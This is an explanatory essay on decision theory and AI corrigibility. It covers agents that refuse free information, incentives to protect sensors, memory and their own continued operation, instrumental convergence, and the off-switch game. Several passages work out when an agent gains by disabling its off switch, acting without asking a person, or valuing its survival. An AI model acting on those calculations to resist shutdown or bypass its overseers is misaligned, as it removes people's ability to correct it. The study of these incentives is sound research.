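The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a theory that lets an agent give the worst outcome of a gamble more weight than expected utility does. The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, then adds each possible improvement in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A common example is r(p) = p², which makes an even chance of $10 or nothing worth only 0.25 × $10 = $2.50 to an agent that values money in proportion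 to its amount.

*Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) uses a lottery with 100 tickets to show why such an agent may refuse free information. The safe option pays $1,000 on every ticket. The risky option pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 on the rest. With r(p) = p², the risky option is worth 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000 = $990.10, so the agent prefers the safe one. If it learned that its ticket was among the first 11, the risky option would be worth about $1,653 and the agent would switch. The options pay the same on the other 89 tickets. Learning whether its ticket is among the first 11 before choosing therefore amounts to taking the risky option, so the agent would pay up to $9.90 not to find out.

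In the original two-goal example, the same attitude to risk makes the agent *more* eager to learn. With r(p) = p², doing A immediately is worth 0.6² × 100 = 36, and following the 80 per cent sensor is worth 0.8² × 100 = 64. The sensor is therefore worth 28 to this agent, compared with 20 to an ordinary one.

A compromise can reverse this. Suppose act C scores 70 whichever goal is right. The sensor is still worth 10 to an ordinary agent, since following it brings 80. The risk-avoiding agent foresees that it would do A after a report of goal 1, because A would then be worth about 73, and C after a report of goal 2. This gives it a 0.08 chance of scoring 0, a 0.44 chance of 70 and a 0.48 chance of 100:

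0.92² × 70 + 0.48² × 30 ≈ 66

Doing C without looking is worth 70, so the agent would rather not look. The reason is the 8 per cent chance that the sensor wrongly reports goal 1 and leads the agent to give up a safe 70. Buchak's explanation of such cases, as Campbell-Moore and Salow report it, is that evidence almost always carries some risk of being misleading in this way. For an expected utility maximiser, the chance of a helpful report always makes up for that risk, but for an agent that prefers safe options it may not.

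Alternatives to expected utility generally face this difficulty. Peter Wakker proved in 1988 that a theory loses the guarantee if it ever lets an outcome shared by two options affect the choice between them. One can test for this by changing the shared outcome and seeing whether the choice changes. In the lottery, if tickets 12 to 100 paid nothing under either option, the agent who had preferred the safe option would now prefer the risky one, valuing it at $20 and the safe one at $12.10.

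Wakker's result assumes that the agent predicts its later choices and treats them as fixed. An agent that could commit to a plan beforehand would plan to do C whatever the sensor reported, so it would have no reason to avoid looking. A designer might instead try to make the agent value accurate beliefs for their own sake. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that this does not help, because an agent that applied the same attitude to risk to the accuracy of its beliefs could still do better by avoiding evidence. Refusing to look may not be a mistake, however. Buchak (2011), in *Can it be Rational to have Faith?*, argues that, under a more permissive theory than expected utility, it can be rational to stop looking for evidence even when looking takes no time, effort or money.

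### An agent with a range of probabilities

The two-goal agent gives goal 1 a probability of exactly 0.6. Some philosophers think an agent with little evidence may instead have a range of probabilities, represented by a set of probability functions. Bradley and Steele give an example with two urns that hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin toss selects an urn, and a bet on a marble from it wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

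Before the agent learns which urn the coin selected, black has a probability of exactly 0.5, because any shortage in one urn is a surplus in the other. The bet then has an expected utility of 1. Once the agent knows the urn, its probability for black widens to the whole range from 0 to 1, which philosophers call dilation. If it judges each option by the lowest expected utility in the range, it now values the bet at −1, so it declines and gets 0. The same happens with either urn, so the agent would give up as much as 1 unit of utility to avoid learning which one was selected.

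A diary can have the same effect on the assistant. Suppose Friday's page has a red or a blue sticker, with equal probability, and the assistant has no idea how the colours relate to lunch and dinner. If red always goes with lunch, the probability of lunch is 1 after red and 0.2 after blue. If blue always goes with lunch, these numbers are reversed. So after seeing either colour, the assistant's probability for lunch ranges from 0.2 to 1, and the lowest expected score for booking lunch is 20. If a compromise worth 50 is available, the assistant will book lunch, worth 60, if it hasn't looked, but will take the compromise if it has. It would therefore give up to 10 points to keep the diary shut. An assistant with precise probabilities that treated the two colours alike would keep its probability for lunch at 0.6 and not care whether the diary was open.

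In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld ask whether a theory of rational choice should ever let an agent pay not to see free data. The only theory they knew of that rules this out is the Bayesian one with a single, well-behaved starting probability distribution. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern also argue that an agent with a set of distributions can do better by ignoring information, even information relevant to its task. Bradley and Steele reply that they prefer a different rule of choice, which permits any option that no other option beats under every distribution in the set. An agent that follows this rule may pay to avoid free information but never has to, so the rule doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep its diary. The warning sign is that the agent expects its range of probabilities to widen whatever it learns.

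### An agent that doubts its own updating

An agent can have precise probabilities, maximise expected utility and still refuse free information if it isn't certain that it will reason correctly afterwards. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth describes Ann, who can bet on the second of two tosses of a coin that may be biased. Whichever side the first toss lands on, she should give that side a probability of 2/3 on the second. She can decline to bet, make a small bet that wins or loses $1, or make a large bet that wins $2 or loses $10. Someone offers to show her the first toss before she chooses.

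If she chooses now, heads and tails are equally likely and she can expect no more than 0. If she sees heads and updates correctly, the small bet on heads is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, and the large one is worth 4/3 − 10/3 = −2. She makes the small bet. But Ann thinks she might read too much into one toss. Neth supposes that she might become 0.9 confident of heads, although at exactly 0.9 both bets look equally good to her, at 0.80 each. At 0.95 the large bet looks better, at 1.40 to 0.90, and she makes it. By her present probabilities it is still worth −2. If ε is her probability of making this mistake, seeing the first toss is worth

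(1 − ε) × 1/3 − ε × 2

This is negative when ε is above 1/7 (about 14 per cent). Ann should then refuse to look, even though looking is free and would tell her something relevant to her bet. This holds even if she would never make the mistake, because the theorem applies only if she is *certain* that she won't.

Neth proves that such doubts never make information more valuable, and that any doubt, however small, makes the value of information negative in some possible decision. Both results assume that the agent's mistakes are unrelated to which act is really best, so it can't have hunches that tend to be right.

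One could try to build an agent that was certain it updated correctly. Neth objects that such an agent, if it did update correctly, could never come to doubt this, even given good evidence that its reasoning was damaged. It is less of a problem if the agent is unsure of a report than if it is unsure of its own reasoning. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends the theorem to reports that the agent is unsure of, representing each report by how strongly it favours one hypothesis over another.

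### Would capable machines have this doubt?

In "Off-Switching Not Guaranteed", Neth argues that capable AI systems will fail the updating condition for two reasons. The first is that exact updating is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method. Approximating it is also NP-hard, and when quantities can vary continuously, no program can update exactly in every case. The second reason is that a machine is a physical system and can malfunction. A sufficiently advanced machine would probably realise this and assign some probability to its own failure. Such a machine might not value learning what a person wants, and its uncertainty would then give it no reason to consult that person.

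The argument succeeds against a guarantee. It gives less support to the prediction that machines will avoid information. NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases of a problem, and the two-goal agent can update on its sensor with a line of arithmetic. How much a doubt matters also depends on the decision. Write G for what the agent gains by learning if it updates correctly, and L for what it loses, compared with acting now, if it does not. The agent should still learn as long as

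ε < G / (G + L)

For the two-goal agent, the worst possible mistake is to do the wrong act after every report. The table's figures are based on this mistake, except in Ann's case.

| Decision | G | L | Doubt above which the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's coin | 1/3 | 2 | 14% |
| A or B, with the 80% sensor | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| A, B or a compromise worth 95, with the 95% sensor | 0.95 | 90 | 1% |
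| A, B or a compromise worth 95, with the 80% sensor | 0 | 75 | any doubt |

An agent that has to bet on one goal still wants to learn even if it has a small doubt. But when a good compromise leaves little to gain from learning, a small doubt makes the agent prefer to avoid the information, and such decisions may be common. This preference is usually weak, because the agent would never give up more than ε × L to avoid the information. With a doubt of one in a thousand, the agent in the last row would give up at most 0.075 points.

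Small mistakes matter even less. Neth's proof uses a decision picked to fit the mistake, in which the best act changes somewhere between the correct probability and the mistaken one. After the 80 per cent sensor reports goal 1, the correct probability of that goal is about 0.86. If the agent might arrive at 0.90 instead, the mistake can make it prefer A to a compromise only if the compromise scores between about 86 and 90. If the compromise scores 88, the mistake would lower the agent's score by 1.28 points on average, so a 10 per cent chance of making it would lower the average by about 0.13 points.

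The doubt matters far more when a mistaken belief could lead to a disaster. If taking an action in error would lose a million points, a one-in-a-thousand doubt can lower the expected score by a thousand points. Neth uses this point to answer the objection that refusals would be rare, replying that a single refusal could have irreversible consequences. He adds that there is no good reason to think refusals would be extremely rare. His evidence is that people often send misleading signals about what they want, but that is a separate problem from faulty updating.

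An agent that doubts its future reasoning could also decide now how to respond to each possible report and have a simple device carry out the plan. The two-goal agent could wire the sensor directly to acts A and B. It would then value the sensor at the full 20, no matter how much it distrusted its later beliefs. This works only if the agent can foresee the possible reports and trusts its current reasoning.

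Checking a machine's reasoning is not enough to test it for this doubt. A tester can ask for its probabilities given each possible report, then show it a report and check whether its new probabilities match, but a machine that passes every time might still doubt itself. A more direct test is to offer it a free report before a choice like Ann's, where one option is a tempting large bet, and see whether it declines to look.

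## From valuing information to protecting sensors, memory and survival

An agent that would accept a free report also has a reason to look after whatever produces the report. In the two-goal example, the agent expects to score 80 with the 80 per cent sensor and 60 without it. Suppose the sensor has an even chance of failing before the agent can read it, and the agent will notice if it fails. The agent then expects 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 60 = 70. A guard that made the sensor certain to work would raise this to 80, so it is worth paying up to 10 points for one. In general,

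price of protecting a source = fall in the chance of losing it × value of the source

A guard that cut the chance of failure from 50 to 20 per cent would be worth 0.3 × 20 = 6.

Protection is worth more if the agent cannot tell when the sensor has failed. Suppose a broken sensor reports one of the goals at random. Its reports are right 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 50 = 65 per cent of the time, so the agent expects 65. The guard is now worth 15, and a light that showed whether the sensor was working would be worth 5 on its own.

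A report also has to reach the agent and stay in its memory until the agent acts. If the sensor, the cable and the memory each work independently with probability 0.9, the whole chain works with probability 0.73 and is worth about 14.6 instead of 20. Making the cable perfect would add about 1.6. But if the memory were sure to fail, a perfect cable would add nothing, so an agent has little reason to protect one part of a chain that is broken elsewhere.

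The agent may also lose points by waiting. If the report arrives tomorrow and the agent can act only once, it should wait as long as the delay loses it fewer than 20 points. Any points it gives up to guard the sensor come out of the same 20. Suppose the delay loses it 15 points and the sensor has an even chance of failing overnight. Without a guard, waiting is worth 70 − 15 = 55, so the agent does A today for 60. With a guard, waiting is worth 65. The guard is therefore worth only 5 points to this agent, half as much as when waiting lost it nothing.

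### Acts that cannot be undone

In the 1970s, economists studied the value of waiting before developing land that nobody could later restore. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced what economists now call quasi-option value, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If nobody will learn anything, waiting only postpones the same decision, and if the act is easy to undo, one can act now and correct it later.

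Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives an example in which an investment costs 1 and returns either 2 or 0, with equal probability. Investing now has an expected gain of zero. An investor who waits one period learns the return first and invests only if it is 2, which gives a 50% chance of gaining 1. If a gain next period counts for β times as much as a gain now, waiting is worth β/2. An investor who waited but learned nothing would still expect zero. Quasi-option value is the difference between the value of waiting with learning and the value of waiting without it, so here it is β/2.

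Acting now is sometimes still better. If the good return is 4 instead of 2, investing now is worth 1, waiting with learning is worth 1.5β, and waiting without learning is worth β. The quasi-option value is still β/2, but waiting is better only if β is above 2/3. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes the 1974 paper's point that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an act, and that people then weigh those benefits against its costs as usual.

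The same example shows that quasi-option value can be larger than the value of the chance to learn. If β is 0.5, the quasi-option value is 0.25, but the investor should invest immediately whether or not waiting would bring information, so the chance to learn is worth nothing. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that the two quantities are distinct and that the value of information in the whole decision bounds quasi-option value. In Traeger's all-or-nothing choice, the value of information is a lower bound.

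In the two-goal example, suppose the agent can't undo either act and the sensor will report tomorrow. Waiting is worth 80 with the report and 60 without it, so the quasi-option value is 20. If the agent could switch from A to B tomorrow without loss, it would have no reason to wait today.

Fisher and Hanemann treat quasi-option value as a correction for decision-makers who replace uncertain quantities with their averages and forget that they will learn more. It is not a separate benefit in a proper analysis. An agent that follows Dewey's rule of choice already plans for what it will learn, so a designer who gave it a bonus for keeping its options open would count the same 20 points twice and make it wait too long.

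### Preference for flexibility

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, started from a person's choices and worked back to the uncertainty that would explain them. The person first chooses a menu and later picks one item from it. A person with a preference for flexibility considers a menu at least as good as any part of it, and may strictly prefer a menu of steak and fish to one with steak alone or fish alone. A person sure of wanting steak would gain nothing from the fish. Kreps proved that one can represent such choices as those of a person who is uncertain about their own future tastes:

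value of menu M = Σₛ P(s) × max Uₛ(x), taking the best x in M

Here s runs over the tastes that the person might turn out to have.

If the two-goal agent will learn the right goal before it acts, the menu {A} is worth 60, {B} is worth 40, and {A, B} is worth 100. With the 80 per cent sensor, {A, B} is worth 80, so adding B to a menu that had only A is worth 20 to the agent. If the agent will learn nothing, adding B is worth nothing, because it would do A anyway.

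Observers can also use the formula to check whether an agent is giving something up for flexibility. If adding an item to a short menu is worth nothing, adding it to a longer menu that contains the short one must also be worth nothing. If an agent refused to give anything up to add B to {A} but gave something up to add it to {A, C}, its behavior would need some other explanation.

A preference for flexibility does not reveal what an agent is uncertain about. A traveller who packs both an umbrella and sunglasses may be unsure only about the weather. The formula also fits tastes that change at random. The technician described earlier offers to draw a card and rewire the agent to be certain of whichever goal he draws. Judged by the tastes it would have afterwards, the agent would always get 100 from {A, B}, although by its present probabilities it can expect only 52. An agent that expects its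 tastes to drift therefore has a reason to keep its options open, but an agent has a reason to keep its sensors accurate only if it has something to discover.

An agent may also prefer to have fewer options. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended Kreps's model to people who sometimes want to commit themselves in advance. Neth's Ann is such a person because she doubts her own reasoning. If her chance of overreacting to the first coin toss is above 1/7, she refuses to look and gets nothing. If someone removed the large bet, she could look safely and expect a third of a dollar, so she would pay up to that much to have it removed.

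### What to protect, and when

The same calculation applies to everything an agent uses to learn its goal. The table shows how much worse off the agent is in the two-goal example when a loss is certain. If the loss is only a risk, the expected harm is that amount multiplied by the probability of the loss.

| What the agent protects | Condition | Cost of losing it |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor | Some possible report would change the act, and the agent cannot easily get the same information elsewhere | 20 for the 80% sensor |
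| Records and memory | The agent will need the contents later and cannot collect them again | About 45 for a report of goal 2; 0 for a report of goal 1 |
| Computing capacity | The agent has evidence that it cannot yet interpret, and could do so in time to act | 4.8 if it could no longer combine two 60% sensors |
| People who know the goal | They know more than the agent's other sources and will tell it truthfully | 40 for the employer's answer, or 20 if the agent has the 80% sensor |
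| Its own operation | The score would be lower if the agent stopped | 80 for an agent with the 80% sensor, if stopping is worth 0 |

The figures for records differ because the agent already prefers A. After a report of goal 2, B is worth about 73 and A about 27. If the agent forgets that report, it will go back to A and lose the difference, about 45.5. If it forgets a report of goal 1, it will still choose A and lose nothing. Before reading the sensor, the agent has a 44 per cent chance of getting a report of goal 2, so it expects to lose 0.44 × 45.5 = 20 if the record is lost, the same as if the sensor is lost. Afterwards, it has a strong reason to protect evidence that changed its mind, but little reason to protect evidence that confirmed its first guess unless it expects to combine that evidence with something new.

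The reason to protect people who know the goal is narrow. The assistant needs the employer to be able to answer the phone and willing to tell the truth, but this gives it no reason to care about the employer's comfort or authority. Once the assistant has a reliable answer and expects no further questions, it no longer has this reason to keep the employer reachable. Any lasting concern for the employer would have to come from the goal itself.

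### The value of continued operation

Suppose that if something destroys the two-goal agent, nobody will do A or B, and the score will be 0. Survival is then worth the score the agent expects to get if it survives.

| Agent | Value of continued operation | Most it would give up to avoid a 10% risk of destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain of its goal, no sensor | 60 | 6 |
| Uncertain of its goal, with the 80% sensor | 80 | 8 |
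| Certain of its goal, and right | 100 | 10 |

Uncertainty about its goal weakens the agent's reason to survive but does not remove it. A way to learn the goal strengthens that reason again. If the sensor were perfect, the uncertain agent would value its survival at 100, as much as the agent that already knew its goal.

Sometimes the prospect of learning is the only reason to continue. Suppose the wrong act now scores −200 instead of 0, and the agent can also do nothing and score 0. Without a sensor, A is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20 and B is worth −80, so the agent does nothing and is indifferent to being destroyed. With the 80 per cent sensor, it can act on the report and expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40, so it would give up to 40 points to survive.

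The value of survival also depends on what happens if the agent stops. If another machine without a sensor would take over and do A, stopping is worth 60. An agent without the sensor then gains nothing by continuing to operate, while an agent with it gains 20. A shutdown that leaves people in charge is more like this case than like destruction, since people may then pursue the right goal themselves.

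An agent that values survival as a means may also risk destruction to learn. Suppose the two-goal agent could get perfect information by entering a building where it might be destroyed. If it survived, it would score 100. Without a sensor, staying outside is worth 60, so the agent should go in if the risk of destruction is below 40 per cent. With the 80 per cent sensor, it should accept a risk of up to 20 per cent.

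### When the reason is weak

A good compromise weakens the reason to protect a source of information, as act C did for the 80 per cent sensor, but it makes survival more valuable. With C worth 95, the agent expects 95 from continuing instead of 80. Designers therefore can't count on compromises to reduce a machine's incentive to stay switched on, even if it has less reason to protect its sensors.

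A short horizon weakens the reason to learn. Suppose the agent acts once a day, and reading the sensor takes the whole first day. Over n days, it can get 60n points by doing A every day, or 80(n − 1) points by reading the sensor first and then acting on the report. Reading is better only if n is more than four. Over 100 days, it is better by 1,920 points.

An agent may have less reason to keep a source of information as it learns. In the discussion under *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, one commenter claims that the information an agent can expect to gain falls to zero "pretty fast". Another points out that the theorem behind this claim covers only the limit, not how quickly the gain approaches it. Either way, the agent still needs to keep its memory and keep running after it has finished with the sensor, because it has to act on what it learned.

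An agent should give up little to protect a source that it can easily replace. If it can get a new sensor for 3 points in time to use it, a guard against an even chance of failure is worth 1.5 points instead of 10. A backup also makes the sensor less valuable. If the employer will answer the phone with probability 0.9, the agent needs the sensor only when the call fails, so the sensor is worth only 0.1 × 20 = 2 points. Guarding a poor source, such as a lone 60 per cent sensor, would be wasteful even if nothing could replace it.

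### Does uncertainty make an agent cautious?

*Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* ties an agent's caution to how much it expects its beliefs to change. This condition is too broad, because the 60 per cent sensor would change the agent's beliefs without giving it a reason to wait. Caution is useful only if the agent expects to learn something that could change what it does.

Even then, whether it should wait or experiment depends on how the information arrives. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish between independent learning, which can happen without development, and dependent learning, which requires it. Biologists can study whether a forest's plants have medical uses without anyone cutting the forest down, so the chance to learn strengthens the case for waiting. But an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is enough oil under the sea to sell, which strengthens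 the case for some drilling.

The two-goal agent can face either situation. If the sensor will report tomorrow whatever the agent does, and A is irreversible, the agent should wait. Now suppose there is no sensor. The agent acts on two days and can learn the right goal only by doing B and seeing the score. Doing A on both days is worth 120. Doing B on the first day is worth 40, but the agent can then do the right act on the second day for 100, for a total of 140. The agent should therefore do B first, even though B is less likely to be right.

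A small trial would be better still. If the agent can learn the answer by putting only a tenth of its effort into B on the first day and the rest into A, it expects 58 points that day and 100 the next. Fisher and Hanemann make the same point about development, where the right amount depends on how much is needed to learn. Possible harm also limits experiments. If trying B at full scale did lasting damage whenever goal 1 was right, the agent should try it only if the damage was below about 33 points, because the experiment gains 20 points on average and goal 1 has a 0.6 probability of being right.

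An agent that delays its final choice until it knows more about its goal can also do harm by protecting its means of learning. The assistant may refuse to book either table before the call but still take a colleague's charger to keep the phone working.

In the example where the wrong act scored −200, the agent without a sensor did not act because a mistake would have scored so badly. Adding the sensor made it willing to act. Learning can therefore make an agent either more or less cautious.

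### Does the argument hold for most goals?

The figures above depend on what the two goals reward. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, called Sia, without knowing any of her desires. Gallow treats her desires as randomly drawn, so that no possible world is more likely to please her than any other. If she has n options, Gallow calls a means "convergent" when her chance of choosing it is greater than 1 in n. She is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, but some biases appear when she has more than two options or makes several choices in a row.

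The bias towards having more choices later most resembles the two-goal agent's interest in flexibility. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia sees a different prize each day and must either take it or wait. With five prizes, she takes the first only if it is her favorite, so the probability that she takes it is 1/5 and the probability that she waits is 4/5. As in Kreps's formula, waiting lets her have the best of the remaining options. But Kreps's chooser is uncertain about their own tastes, while Sia knows hers and only we are uncertain about them.

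Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*, or change her desires in a way that will make her choose *a*. If she cares about the change as well as the prize, there are three possible outcomes. Keeping her desires lets her choose between two of them, and changing her desires gives her the third. If each outcome is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times out of three.

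The remaining bias, towards acts that leave less to chance, may work against learning. Gallow notes that an agent that improves its own thinking may find it harder to predict its later choices. The two-goal agent has the same difficulty, because it knows that it will do A without the sensor but doesn't know what it will do with it. It still prefers to have the sensor because it cares about the score and not about being predictable, but an agent with random desires might care about either.

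Gallow uses a version of Russian roulette to show that the bias towards more choices is not a bias towards survival. Sia, an agent with random desires, can take a safe option that ends the game, or risk death and face the same choice again if she survives. She is more likely to take the risk because more of the possible plans begin with it. Her desires are also as likely to favour her own destruction as any other outcome, whereas the two-goal example valued destruction at 0 and the right act at 100.

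Clark replies that if a goal requires the agent to operate for some time, stopping early must make the agent less likely to achieve it. This is correct, and it applies to the two-goal agent. But Clark assumes a goal of this kind, while Gallow draws goals at random and leaves open whether they require continued operation. Clark's reply does not show how many machines will have such goals, or how much they will give up to keep running.

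Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become one, because it would take too much time and probably fail. The same distinction applies to sensors. The 80 per cent sensor is worth 20 to the two-goal agent, but the agent should not give up 12 to guard it against an even chance of failure, because the protection is worth only 10 on average. Predicting that an agent will protect a source therefore requires knowing what the agent must give up to protect it and how likely the protection is to work, as well as the source's value.

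Other critics question different steps in the general argument. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, says the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. The calculations for the two-goal agent do give one, on which an act promotes the goal if it raises the expected score. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, whereas Gallow accepts a drive to preserve them in many cases. If they are right, an agent might stop caring about which goal is right without being irrational, and would then lose its reason to protect the sensor. As long as it still cares, guarding the sensor serves a goal it has now.

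Even then, the means of protection may conflict with one of the candidate goals. Suppose goal 2 includes leaving other people's equipment alone, and the agent can protect its sensor only by taking a part from somebody else's machine. If taking the part loses 30 points when goal 2 is right, the expected loss is 0.4 × 30 = 12 points. Protecting the sensor from an even chance of failure is worth only 10 points, so the agent should not take the part.

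## When the agent will leave its off switch alone

People usually have a reason for pressing an off switch, so the order to stop can be evidence about the agent's goal, as the office manager's order to go home might be. Even an agent that guards its sensor may therefore have reason to leave its off switch alone, although it cannot read the sensor once it is switched off. An agent defers when it lets another party decide what happens, including whether to switch it off. The off-switch game is a small model of when an agent that is unsure of its goal gains by deferring.

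### The game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a robot considering one act, whose utility to a person, U, can be positive or negative. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot aims to do whatever is best for the person. This makes the setup an assistance game, a model in which a machine tries to maximise a person's utility, which the person knows better than the machine does.

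The robot moves first. It can act without asking, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can propose the act and wait, and the person then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

| Robot's move | Result if the person would say yes | Result if the person would say no |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | U | U |
| Propose the act and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

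Theorem 1 concerns a person who never makes a mistake and so says yes exactly when U is at least zero. Waiting is then never worse than the other two moves. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the act might be good and might be bad, because a yes means that a good act goes ahead and a no means that a bad one does not. The size of the gain is

gain from waiting = min{ P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] }

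If the robot switched itself off, it would lose the expected benefit of the act (the first quantity in the brackets), and if it acted without asking, it would risk the expected harm (the second). Without the option of waiting, it would pick whichever move loses less, so by waiting it gains the smaller quantity.

In the two-goal example, the wrong act scores 0, the same as doing nothing, so an agent that means to do A neither gains nor loses by letting a person stop it. If the wrong act instead does harm and scores −50, doing A at once is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40. An agent that waits for a person who knows the goal scores 100 under goal 1 and 0 under goal 2, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60. The gain of 20 is the expected harm that the person prevents. If the person would also do B herself after switching the agent off, waiting would be worth 100.

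Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this reasoning exactly analogous to the theorem on free information, because the robot learns from the person's decision whether U is positive. The analogy is imperfect because the robot does not choose what to do after learning this. In their game, that difference does not matter if the person never errs, because the robot would make the same choice she does.

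### How much the agent gains

Neth borrows an example from Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). Rob, an AI assistant, must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice approves, and the bookings she would approve are worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking without asking.

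Neth then makes Rob more confident. The booking is now worth anything from −10 to 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Alice would approve nine times out of ten, and the bookings she would approve are worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob still does better by asking, as Theorem 1 guarantees, but only by half a point. If the question interrupted Alice's dinner and the interruption was worth −1 to her, Rob should book without asking.

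The same thing happens when the agent's belief about U follows a normal distribution. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the gain from waiting is about 0.08. Doubling the standard deviation raises it to about 0.40, while doubling the mean instead lowers it to less than 0.01. So the theorem guarantees that an uncertain agent has a reason to leave its off switch alone, but a small delay can outweigh that reason. According to later work on the game, Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the game's main results hold only if getting the person's answer involves no loss.

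### When a refusal tells the agent nothing

The result depends on a connection between the person's choice and the value of the act. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether to press the switch. In the two-goal example with the harmful wrong act, waiting is then worth half of 40, or 20, and the agent does better to act without asking. More generally, if the person says yes with a fixed probability p whatever the act is worth, waiting is worth p × E[U]. This is never more than the larger of E[U], the value of acting, and 0, the value of switching off. An agent that believed people's choices were unrelated to the value of its acts would protect its switch from people as it would from accidents.

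Similarly, an agent that is certain of U can learn nothing more about it from what the person does. If it is sure that the act is worth 100 points, waiting for her decision lowers its expected score by 100 times the chance that she stops it. It therefore bypasses her if there is any chance she will stop it, and is otherwise indifferent to waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such an agent finds waiting optimal only if the person is perfectly rational.

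Their general formula covers all these cases. Here, "no" is the event that the person would stop the act, and "yes" is the event that she would allow it.

gain from waiting = min{ −P(no) × E[U | no], P(yes) × E[U | yes] }

The agent gains by waiting only if learning that the human had refused would lead it to expect harm from the act, and learning that she had agreed would lead it to expect good. For an agent that would otherwise act, the gain depends on what it would conclude from a refusal. If it would still think the act worth doing, it has a reason to avoid asking in a way that lets her stop it. A tester can therefore learn a good deal by asking an agent what it would conclude from a refusal.

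### People who sometimes press the wrong button

Real people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool on her own. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler would not understand a problem if one arose, so showing her a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

To study less extreme cases, they suppose that the person says yes with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where a higher β means more mistakes. With β = 1, she approves an act worth 3 about 95 per cent of the time but an act worth 1 only 73 per cent of the time. Her mistakes are therefore concentrated in decisions where little is at stake. Theorem 2 assumes that the agent's belief about U is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and divides the gain into two parts:

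gain from waiting = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope is how much the person's chance of saying yes rises for each extra point of utility, so it measures how well her answers track what the act is worth. The agent averages this slope over its belief about U. A correction is an answer that overrides the agent's best guess: a no if μ is positive, or a yes if μ is negative. The amount subtracted is what the agent would lose if corrections were just as frequent but random.

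With a mean and standard deviation of 1 again, if the person is always right, her chance of saying yes jumps from 0 to 1 at U = 0. The average slope of that chance is then the agent's probability density at U = 0, about 0.242. The chance of a correction is 0.159, so the gain from waiting is 0.242 − 0.159, or about 0.08, as before. If she makes mistakes at β = 1, the average slope falls to 0.178 and the chance of a correction rises to 0.303, so waiting loses about 0.13 and the agent should act without asking.

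| Person | Gain from waiting, standard deviation 1 | Gain from waiting, standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Makes mistakes, β = 1 | −0.13 | 0.21 |

The same error-prone person can therefore correct the less certain agent but not the more certain one. If the mean were −1, the gains and losses would be the same, but an agent unwilling to wait would switch itself off. At a mean of zero, the agent is willing to wait no matter how many mistakes the person makes, as long as her answers depend at all on the value of the act.

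The assumption that people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake is optimistic. A machine's most important plans may also be the hardest to understand, so people might be most likely to misjudge those plans.

### Why designers cannot simply add doubt

Since uncertainty makes waiting more attractive, a designer might try to make an agent less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who builds a robot for an unknown customer. The customer gives the robot a noisy indication of what she wants, and the designer can make the robot treat that indication as less reliable than it is. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Beyond that point, more uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but lowered the value it produced. The loss was greater when the robot had more acts to choose from, because a robot that learns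 too little from its evidence proposes the wrong one.

Suppose the two-goal agent has the 80 per cent sensor, the wrong act scores −50, and a person who knows the goal can stop the agent. If the agent trusts the sensor as much as it should, it proposes the right act 80 per cent of the time. It then averages 80 points if it waits for the person and 70 if it acts without asking, so its incentive to wait is 10 points. If the designer makes it ignore the sensor, it always proposes A, and averages 60 points if it waits and 40 if it doesn't. This doubles its incentive to wait to 20 points, but it scores 20 points less than it would by waiting and using the sensor.

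### Five numbers that settle the choice

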